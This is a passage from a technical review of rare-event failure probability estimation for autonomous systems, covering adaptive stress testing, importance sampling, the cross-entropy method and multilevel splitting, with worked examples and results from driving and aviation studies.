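The method also needs a probability for every disturbance, which is hard to supply when the disturbances are choices such as changing lanes and each driver's choice depends on the others'. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replaced the likelihood in the search's reward with a neural network trained on people's judgements of which situations look dangerous. For one starting scene, the median share of a failed rollout in which the car broke the driving rules rose from 21% to 32%. But a search with this reward no longer looks for likely failures. The kitchen robot's developer faces a similar difficulty because there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to different wordings of a request.

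### Comparing two systems

Developers releasing a new version often want to know which failures it introduces. Differential stress testing runs the old and new versions in separate copies of the simulator with the same seeds. The reward includes a bonus if the new version fails and a penalty if the old version fails. It also favours a small miss distance for the new version, a large one for the old, and likely disturbances in both.

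Lee and colleagues used this to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They searched 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, ACAS X failed to prevent a near-collision that TCAS avoided. The reverse search found 39 paths in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

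The team found it reassuring that the comparison favoured ACAS X, as ordinary simulation had. But the counts do not measure relative risk. The 28 paths came from 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so ACAS X looks 28% better when counting paths and 55% better when counting starting encounters. Both counts also omit every encounter in which the two systems fail together.

### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

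A detailed simulator may be too slow to run the thousands of rollouts a search needs. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) first finds failures in a faster, less detailed simulator, then transfers them to the detailed one with the backward algorithm, which trains a neural network from a single example. Training in the detailed simulator begins near the end of the example, perhaps with the pedestrian already in front of the car, so the network has only a few disturbances to learn. The starting point then moves back in stages until the network can produce the failure from the original scene.

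In the study's driving tests, this took significantly fewer steps in the more detailed simulator than a direct search did. The study also ran adaptive stress testing on DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator from the chipmaker Nvidia. The approach saves the most steps when failures in the two simulators are similar. If a failure depends on something that only the more detailed simulator models, such as glare on a camera, the search in the simpler simulator won't produce an example of it to use in the detailed one.

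### Why the likeliest path is not the failure probability

Suppose the kitchen robot's most likely failure path has probability 10⁻⁸, and 10,000 other paths have probability 10⁻⁹ each. The total failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, and the path the search found accounts for 0.1% of it. A developer who compared 10⁻⁸ with the target of 10⁻⁶ would conclude that the robot was a hundred times safer than required, when it would actually injure people at ten times the permitted rate.

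Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure. This bound applies to each failure path separately and doesn't limit how many paths there are. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren et al. acknowledge that the search can get stuck on a less likely one.

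Running the search longer does not reveal the missing probability. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, explain that with enough training the best solutions all become small variations on one path. That path may not belong to the failure mode (a group of neighbouring failures with a shared cause) that injures the most people. With 50 disturbances, a mode twice as wide as another in every direction has about 10¹⁵ times the volume, so it could contribute far more injuries even if its most likely path were a million times less likely.

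When disturbances are continuous, any exact sequence has probability zero, so the studies report a probability density instead. Its value depends on the units. If a path contains 50 turn rates, switching from degrees to radians multiplies its density by about 10⁸⁸, even though the flight is the same.

Lee and colleagues reported a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the near-collision in which the aircraft crossed in altitude. Such densities are not probabilities, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake them for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Other researchers ran about six million encounters from the same traffic model with a later version of ACAS X and found a near-collision probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter.

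The search is still useful for debugging. If the 10,000 other paths share a cause with the one it found, a single repair could remove them all. An engineer has to examine the failure to judge whether they do, because the likelihood score doesn't show what causes a failure.

### Using a learned failure policy to estimate p

Lipkis and Agogino extended stress testing to estimate the probability of failure. They train a failure policy, which maps any state of the simulation to the disturbance that best continues a likely path to failure. They then run new rollouts with random disturbances clustered around the policy's choices. These disturbances come from a proposal distribution, which produces failures more often than P0 does. Each failure counts in proportion to its importance weight, which corrects for how much more often the proposal produces it.

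They tested this on a simple problem in which an aircraft approaches a runway through ten random gusts and fails if it ends up too far to the left or right. The aircraft doesn't steer, so a formula gives the exact failure probability, 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training rollouts, the policy had learned to push the aircraft off course in both directions. At each step of the estimate, the program drew an ordinary gust and, 95% of the time, added the policy's push to it.

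Ten million of these rollouts gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate is 19% below the true value and quite uncertain, but plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 trillion rollouts to reach the same standard error.

The estimate depends on how well the policy has learned, and partly trained policies consistently underestimated it. Even a perfect policy follows only the most likely failure from each state, so it can miss others. Lipkis and Agogino also report that accuracy tends to fall as rollouts get longer, which is a concern for a kitchen task with 360 steps instead of ten.

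*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), by the same two researchers, replaces the weighting with a Markov chain. The chain starts from a failure that stress testing has found and explores around it through small random changes. On another problem, where the failure probability is known to be 9.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten million rollouts gave an estimate of 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of about a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

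Both test problems take almost no compute to simulate, whereas ten million rollouts of the kitchen robot would cost $9.5 million at $0.95 each. A target of 10⁻⁶ might need fewer rollouts because it is much less extreme than the probabilities in these tests, but the robot's behaviour is much harder for a failure policy to learn than the drift of an aircraft that never steers.

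## Importance sampling: turning found failures into a probability

The runway estimate by Lipkis and Agogino is an example of importance sampling, a general way to measure rare events. The tester draws rollouts from a proposal distribution with density q instead of from P0, whose density is p₀, and counts each failure as its importance weight,

w(x) = p₀(x) / q(x).

If a child reaches for a hot pan 1,000 times as often under the proposal distribution as in real kitchens, each injury in such a scene counts as 1/1,000 of an injury.

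### The estimator and the ideal proposal

After n rollouts, the estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) ≤ γ},

where 1{...} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average, because q cancels:

E[p̂] = ∫ q(x) · (p₀(x)/q(x)) · 1{f(x) ≤ γ} dx = ∫ p₀(x) · 1{f(x) ≤ γ} dx = p.

The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur under P0. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) states this condition. The proposal may leave out only scenarios that cannot fail. If dogs cause a third of the kitchen robot's injuries and the proposal never includes a dog, the estimate settles at two thirds of p, however many rollouts the tester runs.

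Any proposal that meets the condition gives the right answer on average. The choice of proposal affects the variance, which is

( E_q[ w(X)² · 1{f(X) ≤ γ} ] − p² ) / n.

One proposal reduces this to zero. It is the operating distribution restricted to failures, with density

p*(x) = p₀(x) · 1{f(x) ≤ γ} / p.

Every rollout from p* fails and has a weight of exactly p, the failure probability, so a single rollout would give the answer. Nobody can use p* directly, because its formula contains p and sampling from it requires knowing which scenarios fail. Practical methods search for a usable distribution close to p*.

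### A worked example

Suppose the robot fails exactly when X, a random number with a standard normal distribution, is at least 4. The failure probability is then about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million samples to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead, with the same spread. Half of the draws fail. The weight is the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to

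w(x) = exp(8 − 4x).

A failure at 4 counts as about 1/3,000, and a failure at 5 counts as about 1/160,000 because it is rarer under P0. The average squared contribution is e¹⁶ · P(X ≥ 8) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.5 times p². A relative error of 10% therefore requires (5.5 − 1)/0.1² ≈ 450 samples, about 7,000 times fewer than with plain sampling.

Moving the proposal further into the failure region would make the estimate less efficient. With a normal centred at 8, more than 99.99% of draws fail, yet reaching a 10% relative error takes 1.1 million samples. Most failures under P0 lie just above 4, where this proposal rarely samples, and the few draws that land there have far larger weights than the rest. A high failure rate under the proposal doesn't guarantee an efficient estimate, because the failures must also be ones that are likely under P0.

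### The cross-entropy method

In the example, anyone can see where to put the proposal. For a robot, a program has to find it. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions that have adjustable settings θ, such as normals with a movable centre, and looks for the member closest to p*. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p* ‖ q) = E_{p*}[ log( p*(X) / q(X) ) ],

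which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q gives less density to typical failures. Minimising it over θ amounts to fitting the family to a set of failures by maximum likelihood. At the outset, though, the tester has few failures or none, so the method starts with an easier threshold and tightens it:

1. Run a batch of rollouts from the current proposal.
2. Find the score that separates the least safe few per cent of the batch from the rest. Use it as a temporary threshold, or use γ itself once the score has fallen that far.
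3. Keep the rollouts at or below the threshold, and weight each one by p₀/q.
4. Refit the proposal to the weighted rollouts, and go back to the first step.
5. When the proposal is good enough, draw a fresh batch from it and compute p̂.

In the one-number example, we take the worst 10% of samples each time and let only the centre move. With large batches, the centre goes from 0 to 1.75, then 3.32, then 4.23, where it stays. The final proposal needs about 450 samples, the same as the one chosen by hand.

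The method can fail if the proposal's spread can also change. The normal closest to p* has a standard deviation of only 0.22, because most failures are clustered just above 4. Its density falls so fast that a draw at 6 would have a weight of about 1.5 million, while the probability being estimated is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Such draws almost never happen, but the formulas in Beh and colleagues show that they make the variance infinite. A practical remedy is to keep the proposal at least as wide as P0.

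### Six cars on a highway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a full self-driving system, which drives one of six cars on about 2 km of simulated Californian highway. The tester can vary each car's starting position, angle and speed, along with 404 weights of a neural network that drives the other five cars. The team trained several such networks to imitate drivers in highway recordings and used the differences between them to define a distribution over driving styles. The search has about 500 dimensions in total.

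The safety score was the shortest time to collision during the rollout, measured from the centre of the tested car. A score below the threshold doesn't always mean a crash. Two of the team's example videos show rollouts that scored 0.23 seconds, and only one of them ends in a crash.

To keep the importance weights numerically stable, the team let the centre for each network weight move by at most 0.01 and kept the spread fixed. Even so, under the learned proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. Across the experiments, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The variance matters more than the number of events, as the worked example shows. For a tested car that drives by laser range sensing, the variance fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold.

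The table gives the estimates for that car, in dangerous events per million rollouts, with standard errors. The first column of estimates is the reference.

| Threshold (seconds) | Plain sampling, 1.3 million rollouts | Importance sampling, 100,000 rollouts | Plain sampling, 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
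| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Three of the four importance-sampling estimates are below the reference. At 0.19 seconds the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, more than chance usually produces. A proposal that misses some kinds of failure would lead to an underestimate like this. At the two higher thresholds, plain sampling with the same number of rollouts came closer to the reference. Importance sampling improved precision most clearly at 0.15 seconds, where its standard error was half that of plain sampling.

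The comparison also leaves out the rollouts used to learn the proposal. The team ran 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, or 500,000 in all, before drawing the 100,000 for the estimate. Plain sampling with all 600,000 would have given a smaller standard error at every threshold in the table. The learning rollouts matter less when failures are rarer, because plain sampling then needs many more rollouts.

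For a second car, which steered by camera images, the team reused the method's settings, and learning took fewer rollouts (20,000). The proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. With 50,000 rollouts each, the importance-sampling estimates were between 33% and 56% lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. O'Kelly and colleagues consider the lower estimates better calibrated because their variance was lower, but they report no larger run for this car that could show which estimates were closer to the true probability.

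Much larger gains are possible when few things vary. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, tested how an automated car reacts when another car cuts in. Only the other car's speed, the gap between the cars and the time to collision varied. Importance sampling made the evaluation faster by almost four orders of magnitude.

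Huang and colleagues also improved the model of P0. Their earlier work had fitted a single standard curve to each variable. The many ordinary lane changes largely determined the curve's shape, so it could fit poorly for the rare, close cut-ins that cause crashes. An error there affects the estimate directly, because every weight has p₀ in its numerator. In the newer work, they divided the range into segments and fitted each one separately, which gave more accurate results.

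For the kitchen robot, a 16-fold reduction in variance would cut the rollouts needed for 10% precision from 100 million to about 6.3 million, and the cost from $95 million to $5.9 million. These figures assume the gain carries over to a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and exclude the cost of learning the proposal.

### Learning from weaker versions of the robot

The cross-entropy method has almost nothing to learn from when failures are rare and a test reports only whether the robot failed.

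Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got around this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent. Developers who train a controller by reinforcement learning run it hundreds of thousands of times, and the half-trained versions fail often. The team recorded each run's starting conditions, its outcome and how far training had progressed, then trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from a given start.

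In their setting the tester chooses the starting conditions x, and the rest of the rollout is random and outside the tester's control. A kitchen-robot tester is in this position if the language model runs on another company's servers and its random draws can't be fixed. The same start may then fail on one run and succeed on the next. If g(x) is the true chance of failure from x, the average squared contribution is

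∫ p₀(x)² g(x) / q(x) dx,

and the proposal that makes this smallest is

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) √g(x).

If two starting poses are equally common, but one fails once in 100 runs and the other once in 10,000, the best proposal samples the first pose ten times as often as the second. Using g without the square root would sample it 100 times as often, leaving too few runs from the second pose and giving each of its failures a very large weight. If every start either always fails or never fails, the square root makes no difference and the formula gives p* again.

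To sample from this proposal, the program draws a start from P0 and accepts it with probability √g(x), using the network's prediction for g. It repeats this until it accepts a start, then runs the agent. Each failure counts as 1/√g(x), and the program multiplies the average over runs by the mean of √g over many starts drawn from P0. Computing that mean requires only the network, not simulation. The network only has to learn the relative risk of different starts, because if all its predictions are too high by the same factor, the factor cancels.

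Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid learning to stand and on a car in a racing simulator. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A search guided by the predictor found a fall in the typical humanoid after 33 episodes on average.

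Estimating the failure probability took more work. The team asked how many episodes each method needs to come within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

| Agent | Plain sampling | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |
| Racing car | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |

The saving is a factor of 34 for the humanoid and about 15 for the car. The team checked these results against long plain runs, 20 million episodes for the humanoid, which is more convincing than a small standard error would be. Collecting the training data takes no extra work, since the developer has to train the agent anyway.

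The predictor also helped choose between versions. The team compared 50 humanoid controllers saved at different points in training. With plain sampling, 36 had never failed by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. Selecting by the predictor-guided estimates gave a controller more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling would select on average. Later versions were not always safer, so taking the last one would have been a poor choice.

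This method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. The assumption holds fairly well for falls, because a pose that is hard to balance from is hard for most controllers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier agents. For example, an early version of a kitchen robot might burn people because it drops pans, while the finished version holds pans firmly but burns people because it misunderstands "pass it here". A predictor trained on the dropped pans would select the wrong scenes to test.

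The team suggests running plain sampling alongside importance sampling as a safeguard, and using the plain sampling result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it protects the tester only when failures are common enough for plain sampling to find them.

### Why weights break down over long rollouts

Uesato and colleagues changed only the start of each rollout. Many dangers develop along the way, so a tester may want to alter the disturbance at every step, as adaptive stress testing does. The weight is then a product over the steps,

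w = ∏ₜ p₀(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the simulation and xₜ the disturbance. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, derive this formula. The terms for the robot's own behaviour are the same in the numerator and denominator and cancel, so the robot can remain a black box.

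Multiplying many ratios makes small errors grow. Suppose each step has one normally distributed disturbance, and the proposal's centre is 0.3 standard deviations away from the ideal one. This hardly matters in a ten-step rollout, where the median rollout contributes 64% as much to the estimate as the average rollout. Over the 360 steps of a kitchen task, the median rollout contributes about a ten-millionth as much as the average. Almost the whole estimate then comes from a few rollouts with huge weights, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy. Until one of those rollouts is sampled, the estimate is usually far too low.

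Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples it takes to avoid this. For a rare event, the number is roughly

n ≈ exp( D(p* ‖ q) ).

With far more samples than this, the ratio of the estimate to the true value is close to 1, while with far fewer the estimate is likely to be too low. In plain sampling, q is P0 itself, so p*/q equals 1/p for every failure, the divergence is log(1/p), and n is about 1/p, which matches the known result.

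In the kitchen example, an error of 0.3 standard deviations per step adds 0.3²/2 = 0.045 to the divergence at each step, which comes to 0.45 over ten steps and 16.2 over 360. Importance sampling then needs about e^16.2, or 11 million, samples, while plain sampling needs only about a million to start producing failures at p = 10⁻⁶. A proposal that is nearly right at every step can therefore require more samples than plain sampling. By the same formula, an error of 0.1 standard deviations per step would require only six samples, and an error of 0.5 would require more than 10¹⁹.

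The required sample size grows when each step has several disturbances. If five numbers describe how a person moves in each half-second, an error of only 0.1 in each number brings the divergence to 9 and the sample size to about 8,000.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theorem has a margin that depends on how much log(p*/q) varies between failures. Over 360 steps with errors of 0.3, a typical variation changes a figure by a factor of about 300 in either direction. Beh and colleagues remove this margin with an exact condition. As problems become harder, the estimate stays accurate if and only if the ratio p*/q, computed for a failure drawn from p*, becomes negligible compared with n.

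The required sample size can be small even when the variance is infinite. In the worked example, the narrow normal's KL divergence from p* is only about 0.38, but its estimator has infinite variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance depends on squared weights, so rare, very large weights dominate it, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights. An estimator with infinite variance can still be close to the right answer most of the time, but the usual confidence interval is not justified. Testers who need an error bar therefore have to control the variance as well as the divergence.

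### Proposals for long rollouts

One way to limit the damage is to leave most steps unchanged, because a step where the proposal equals P0 multiplies the weight by exactly 1 and adds nothing to the divergence. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers that behave normally most of the time and become dangerous only at critical moments. Their training method removes the uneventful stretches and joins the critical moments together, so the network learns from the few steps that affect safety. They tested an automated car on physical tracks with simulated traffic around it and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

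This works best when danger comes in short episodes, such as a car cutting in. If the kitchen robot burns someone only after a minute of small misjudgements, there may be no small set of critical steps to alter.

Delecki and colleagues instead make each disturbance depend on the current state. A neural network takes in the state and returns the centre and spread of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. For a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum leans. A fixed proposal can't do this because its distribution doesn't depend on the pendulum's state.

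The network learns by imitating a set of trajectories. In each round, it generates new ones, and a random acceptance rule decides which of them replace trajectories in the set. The rule favours trajectories that are likely under P0 and close to failure, so the set gradually comes to resemble real failures. All the generated rollouts also count towards the final estimate, so none are used only for training.

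The table shows the average size of the error, as a percentage of the reference probability, over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
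| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values come from ten million plain rollouts and have standard errors of 4% to 7%, so the study could not detect errors much smaller than the smallest ones in the table. On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction, so it found only one of the two ways to fall and its estimate was about half the true probability.

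At the kitchen robot's price per rollout, 50,000 rollouts would cost $47,500, which a developer could afford for every major release. But the largest system in the table has a state of 13 numbers. A kitchen has people, pans, pets and an ongoing conversation, and a network that chooses disturbances from the state would need a compact description of all of them.

Another approach is to search in a different space. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns samples from a standard normal distribution into samples that resemble a dataset. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) trained flows on simulation outcomes and fitted the proposal in the latent space, where the normal distribution is defined. Outcomes in the original space can form separate clusters with almost nothing between them,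 and a simple proposal wastes many of its samples in the gaps. In the latent space, the probability is spread smoothly around one centre.

For a racing car drifting around a corner, the cross-entropy method with a flow gave estimates that were 4% too low on average, and repeated runs differed by about 1%. Without the flow, the average was about right, but individual runs were typically off by 66%. For a small wheeled robot, estimates with the flow were 48% too high, and those without the flow were 54% too low.

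On the much harder F-16 test, the flow-based estimates were 61% too low, and the ordinary ones missed nearly all of the failure probability. Failures in this test were also fairly common, at 0.43% of simulations, so the million simulations that Kruse and colleagues used to train the flow would have contained about 4,300 of them. Counting those would have measured the probability to within about 1.5%. A trained flow could still save work if the developer later changes the definition of failure, because it can be reused. For failures with a probability of 10⁻⁶, a million training simulations would contain about one example.

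## Splitting and bridge sampling: reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. It uses no proposal distribution or importance weights, so long rollouts can't cause weight degeneracy. Physicists introduced the idea in the 1950s to study particle transmission, and structural engineers later developed it under the name subset simulation. Cérou and Guyader (2014) treat the two as the same method in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*.

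### A product of larger probabilities

The tester uses a series of thresholds L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ, each stricter than the one before. A rollout that scores below L₂ also scores below L₁, so the failure probability factorises:

p = P(f ≤ L₁) × P(f ≤ L₂ | f ≤ L₁) × … × P(f ≤ γ | f ≤ L_{K−1}).

For the kitchen robot, the first factor might be the chance that a hot pan comes within 60 cm of a person. The next might be the chance that it comes within 30 cm, given that it has come within 60 cm. Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest number of rollouts, even if contact is extremely rare.

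Nobody knows in advance which thresholds give convenient probabilities, so adaptive versions choose them during the run. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Draw N rollouts from P0 and sort them by safety score.
2. Set the next threshold so that a fixed share of them, say the least safe 10%, falls below it. Use γ itself once the scores are low enough.
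3. Record the fraction below the threshold.
4. Discard the other rollouts and replace them with copies of the survivors.
5. Change the copies at random without letting them rise back above the threshold, then sort again.

The estimate of p is the product of the recorded fractions.

The random changes must preserve the distribution P0 restricted to rollouts below the current threshold. The Metropolis–Hastings rule is a standard way to do this. The program proposes a small change, such as moving a person 5 cm, and runs the new scenario. It rejects the change if the score is above the threshold. Otherwise it accepts the change with probability p₀(new)/p₀(old), or always if the new scenario is more likely than the old one. Every proposal requires a rollout, even if it is rejected.

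### Six stages to one in a million

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, each of six stages has a probability of exactly 0.1, and the tester has 1,000 independent rollouts per stage. The relative variance of each recorded fraction is

(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add if they are small. Here the total is 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. The 6,000 rollouts would cost the kitchen robot's developer $5,700. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million rollouts for the same precision, which would cost $17.6 million. For a relative error of 10%, splitting needs 32,400 rollouts instead of 100 million.

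The advantage grows as failures get rarer. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine stages, and 9,000 rollouts give a relative error of 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion rollouts for the same error.

Real runs have a higher variance than the idealised case, because the 1,000 rollouts in a later stage all descend from 100 survivors and resemble them. Cérou and Guyader prove that, with many rollouts, the idealised variance is a lower limit, and that the excess depends on how thoroughly the random changes separate each copy from its parent. If each copy needs ten changes, the six-stage run takes about 51,000 rollouts and costs $48,000. Cérou and Guyader also show that, with many rollouts, choosing the thresholds during the run is as precise as fixing the best thresholds beforehand.

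Keeping half of the rollouts at each stage instead of a tenth lowers the idealised error from 23% to 14%, but it takes 20 stages instead of six. The stages have to run one after another, so a developer with many computers may prefer fewer stages with more rollouts in each.

### What the method needs

Splitting needs a score that falls gradually as a simulation approaches failure. If a test reports only pass or fail, there are no intermediate thresholds and the method reduces to plain Monte Carlo. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the hand-made score the bottleneck of subset simulation. They replaced it with a learned score that measures how close an input lies to known failures in a neural network's internal representation. They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that misread 0.40% of randomly altered images. Conventional subset simulation estimated the rate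 at 0.96%, an error they attribute to a badly set threshold, while the learned scores gave 0.40%. Learning the score requires labelled failures, which are easy to collect when the failure rate is 0.40%. If the rate were one in a million, a developer would first have to find some failures by falsification or stress testing.

The tester must also be able to perturb a rollout or restart it partway. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes restarting. The program saves the simulator's full state when a rollout crosses a threshold, then continues from that state several times with new random draws. Most simulators that advance in time steps allow this. For the kitchen robot, the saved state would have to include the planner's conversation so far and any half-finished skill. Restarting is useless if all the randomness lies in the starting scene, because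 every continuation would be identical.

Finally, the copies have to spread out, which statisticians call good mixing. If they barely move, 1,000 rollouts may descend from three ancestors and contain little more information than those three. Good mixing is harder to achieve when more quantities vary. Engineers at a large carmaker said in *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) that they already use similar techniques, and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

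### When the score drops without warning

Suppose the kitchen robot sometimes confuses two people's names and swings round with a hot pan to the wrong person. The pan stays a metre from everyone until the robot turns, then hits someone half a second later. The early stages keep rollouts in which people happen to stand near the arm. They discard most rollouts with easily confused names, because the pan's distance from people doesn't distinguish these from harmless rollouts until the robot turns.

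Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, measured this effect on a problem with two normally distributed inputs. Failure occurs if the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5, and the first route accounts for about 99% of the failure probability. The score falls slowly along the first route until a sudden drop near the end, but it falls steeply at first along the second, so the early stages fill up with rollouts heading towards the less likely failure.

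Over 10,000 runs with 500 samples per stage, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. But most runs grossly underestimated the probability, and a minority of high estimates raised the average. The root-mean-square error was a factor of almost 80. A tester normally runs the method once and can't tell a low estimate from a correct one.

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the input space into sectors and keep survivors in each. The error fell to a factor of about three when the sectors were well chosen, but it did not improve when one sector contained the main failure mode and half of the minor one. The tester therefore needs some idea of where the failures are. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, had already warned that subset simulation relies on assumptions that are not obvious about the shape of the failure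 region, and called for ways to check them.

An AI agent can sometimes find failures that following a score does not reach. In *Triggering the Inevitable*, Girma (2026) gave an agent the documentation of three simulated robot environments and a description of the failure to look for, which can be as rare as one in 10⁸ trajectories. After a one-time phase of writing and running its own search code, the agent produced a failure on the first trajectory in every evaluation. This method is a form of falsification, which finds failures without estimating their probability p.

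### A commercial driving system

Norden and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI. In their simulations, OpenPilot drove among five other cars on about a kilometre of highway for up to ten seconds, in varying weather. A rollout counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some near misses.

This happened in about one in 10,000 simulations, or once every 1,250 miles. At this threshold, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain rollouts. In the ideal case, four stages with a probability of 0.1 each would reduce it by a factor of about 70, so imperfect mixing and the computation needed for the random changes probably removed most of the gain. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain sampling was more efficient.

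The failures formed four clusters, which differed in weather (sun or rain) and in how fast the cars were closing on each other. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The vision software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car in front, but the planning software handled that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed the fault. The estimated failure rate may be higher than the rate for real cars, because most cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which the simulator could not model.

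### Splitting with traffic rules

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) used the robustness of a temporal-logic formula as the score. The tested car had to change lanes around an obstacle in a four-second simulation of 40 steps. The only randomness came from the car's perception. At each step, a statistical model fitted to the errors of a real laser-based detector determined which vehicles the car missed and how far off it placed the others.

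Each of the four traffic rules has the form "always…", so its robustness never rises as the rollout goes on. That makes it easy to find where a surviving rollout first crossed the current threshold. The program copies that rollout up to the crossing and simulates the rest again with new perception errors. It also stores the intermediate robustness values, so it doesn't have to evaluate the formula from the beginning each time.

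The study started with 250 rollouts and replaced the safest 25 at each stage. The table gives the average estimates over five repetitions. The importance sampler used a neural-network proposal trained by the cross-entropy method.

| Rule | Reference (100,000 plain rollouts) | Splitting | Importance sampling | 250 plain rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
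| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were off by at most about 30% on the first three rules, while importance sampling's were too low by a factor of more than 1,000 on all four. On the third rule, the importance sampling proposal produced more failures as training went on, yet the estimate kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the proposal had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures. Importance sampling can still work at this length, since the state-dependent proposals of Delecki and colleagues did fairly well on aircraft encounters that also lasted 40 steps.

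The comparison with plain sampling is less fair. If splitting discards a tenth of the rollouts at each stage, it needs about 59 stages to reach a probability of 0.002, which adds roughly 1,475 partial reruns to the original 250 rollouts. For the braking rule, plain sampling with 1,725 full rollouts would have a standard error of about 0.0011, compared with a reported spread of 0.0021 for splitting. Partial reruns take less computation than full ones, however, and Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the differing budgets complicate the comparison.

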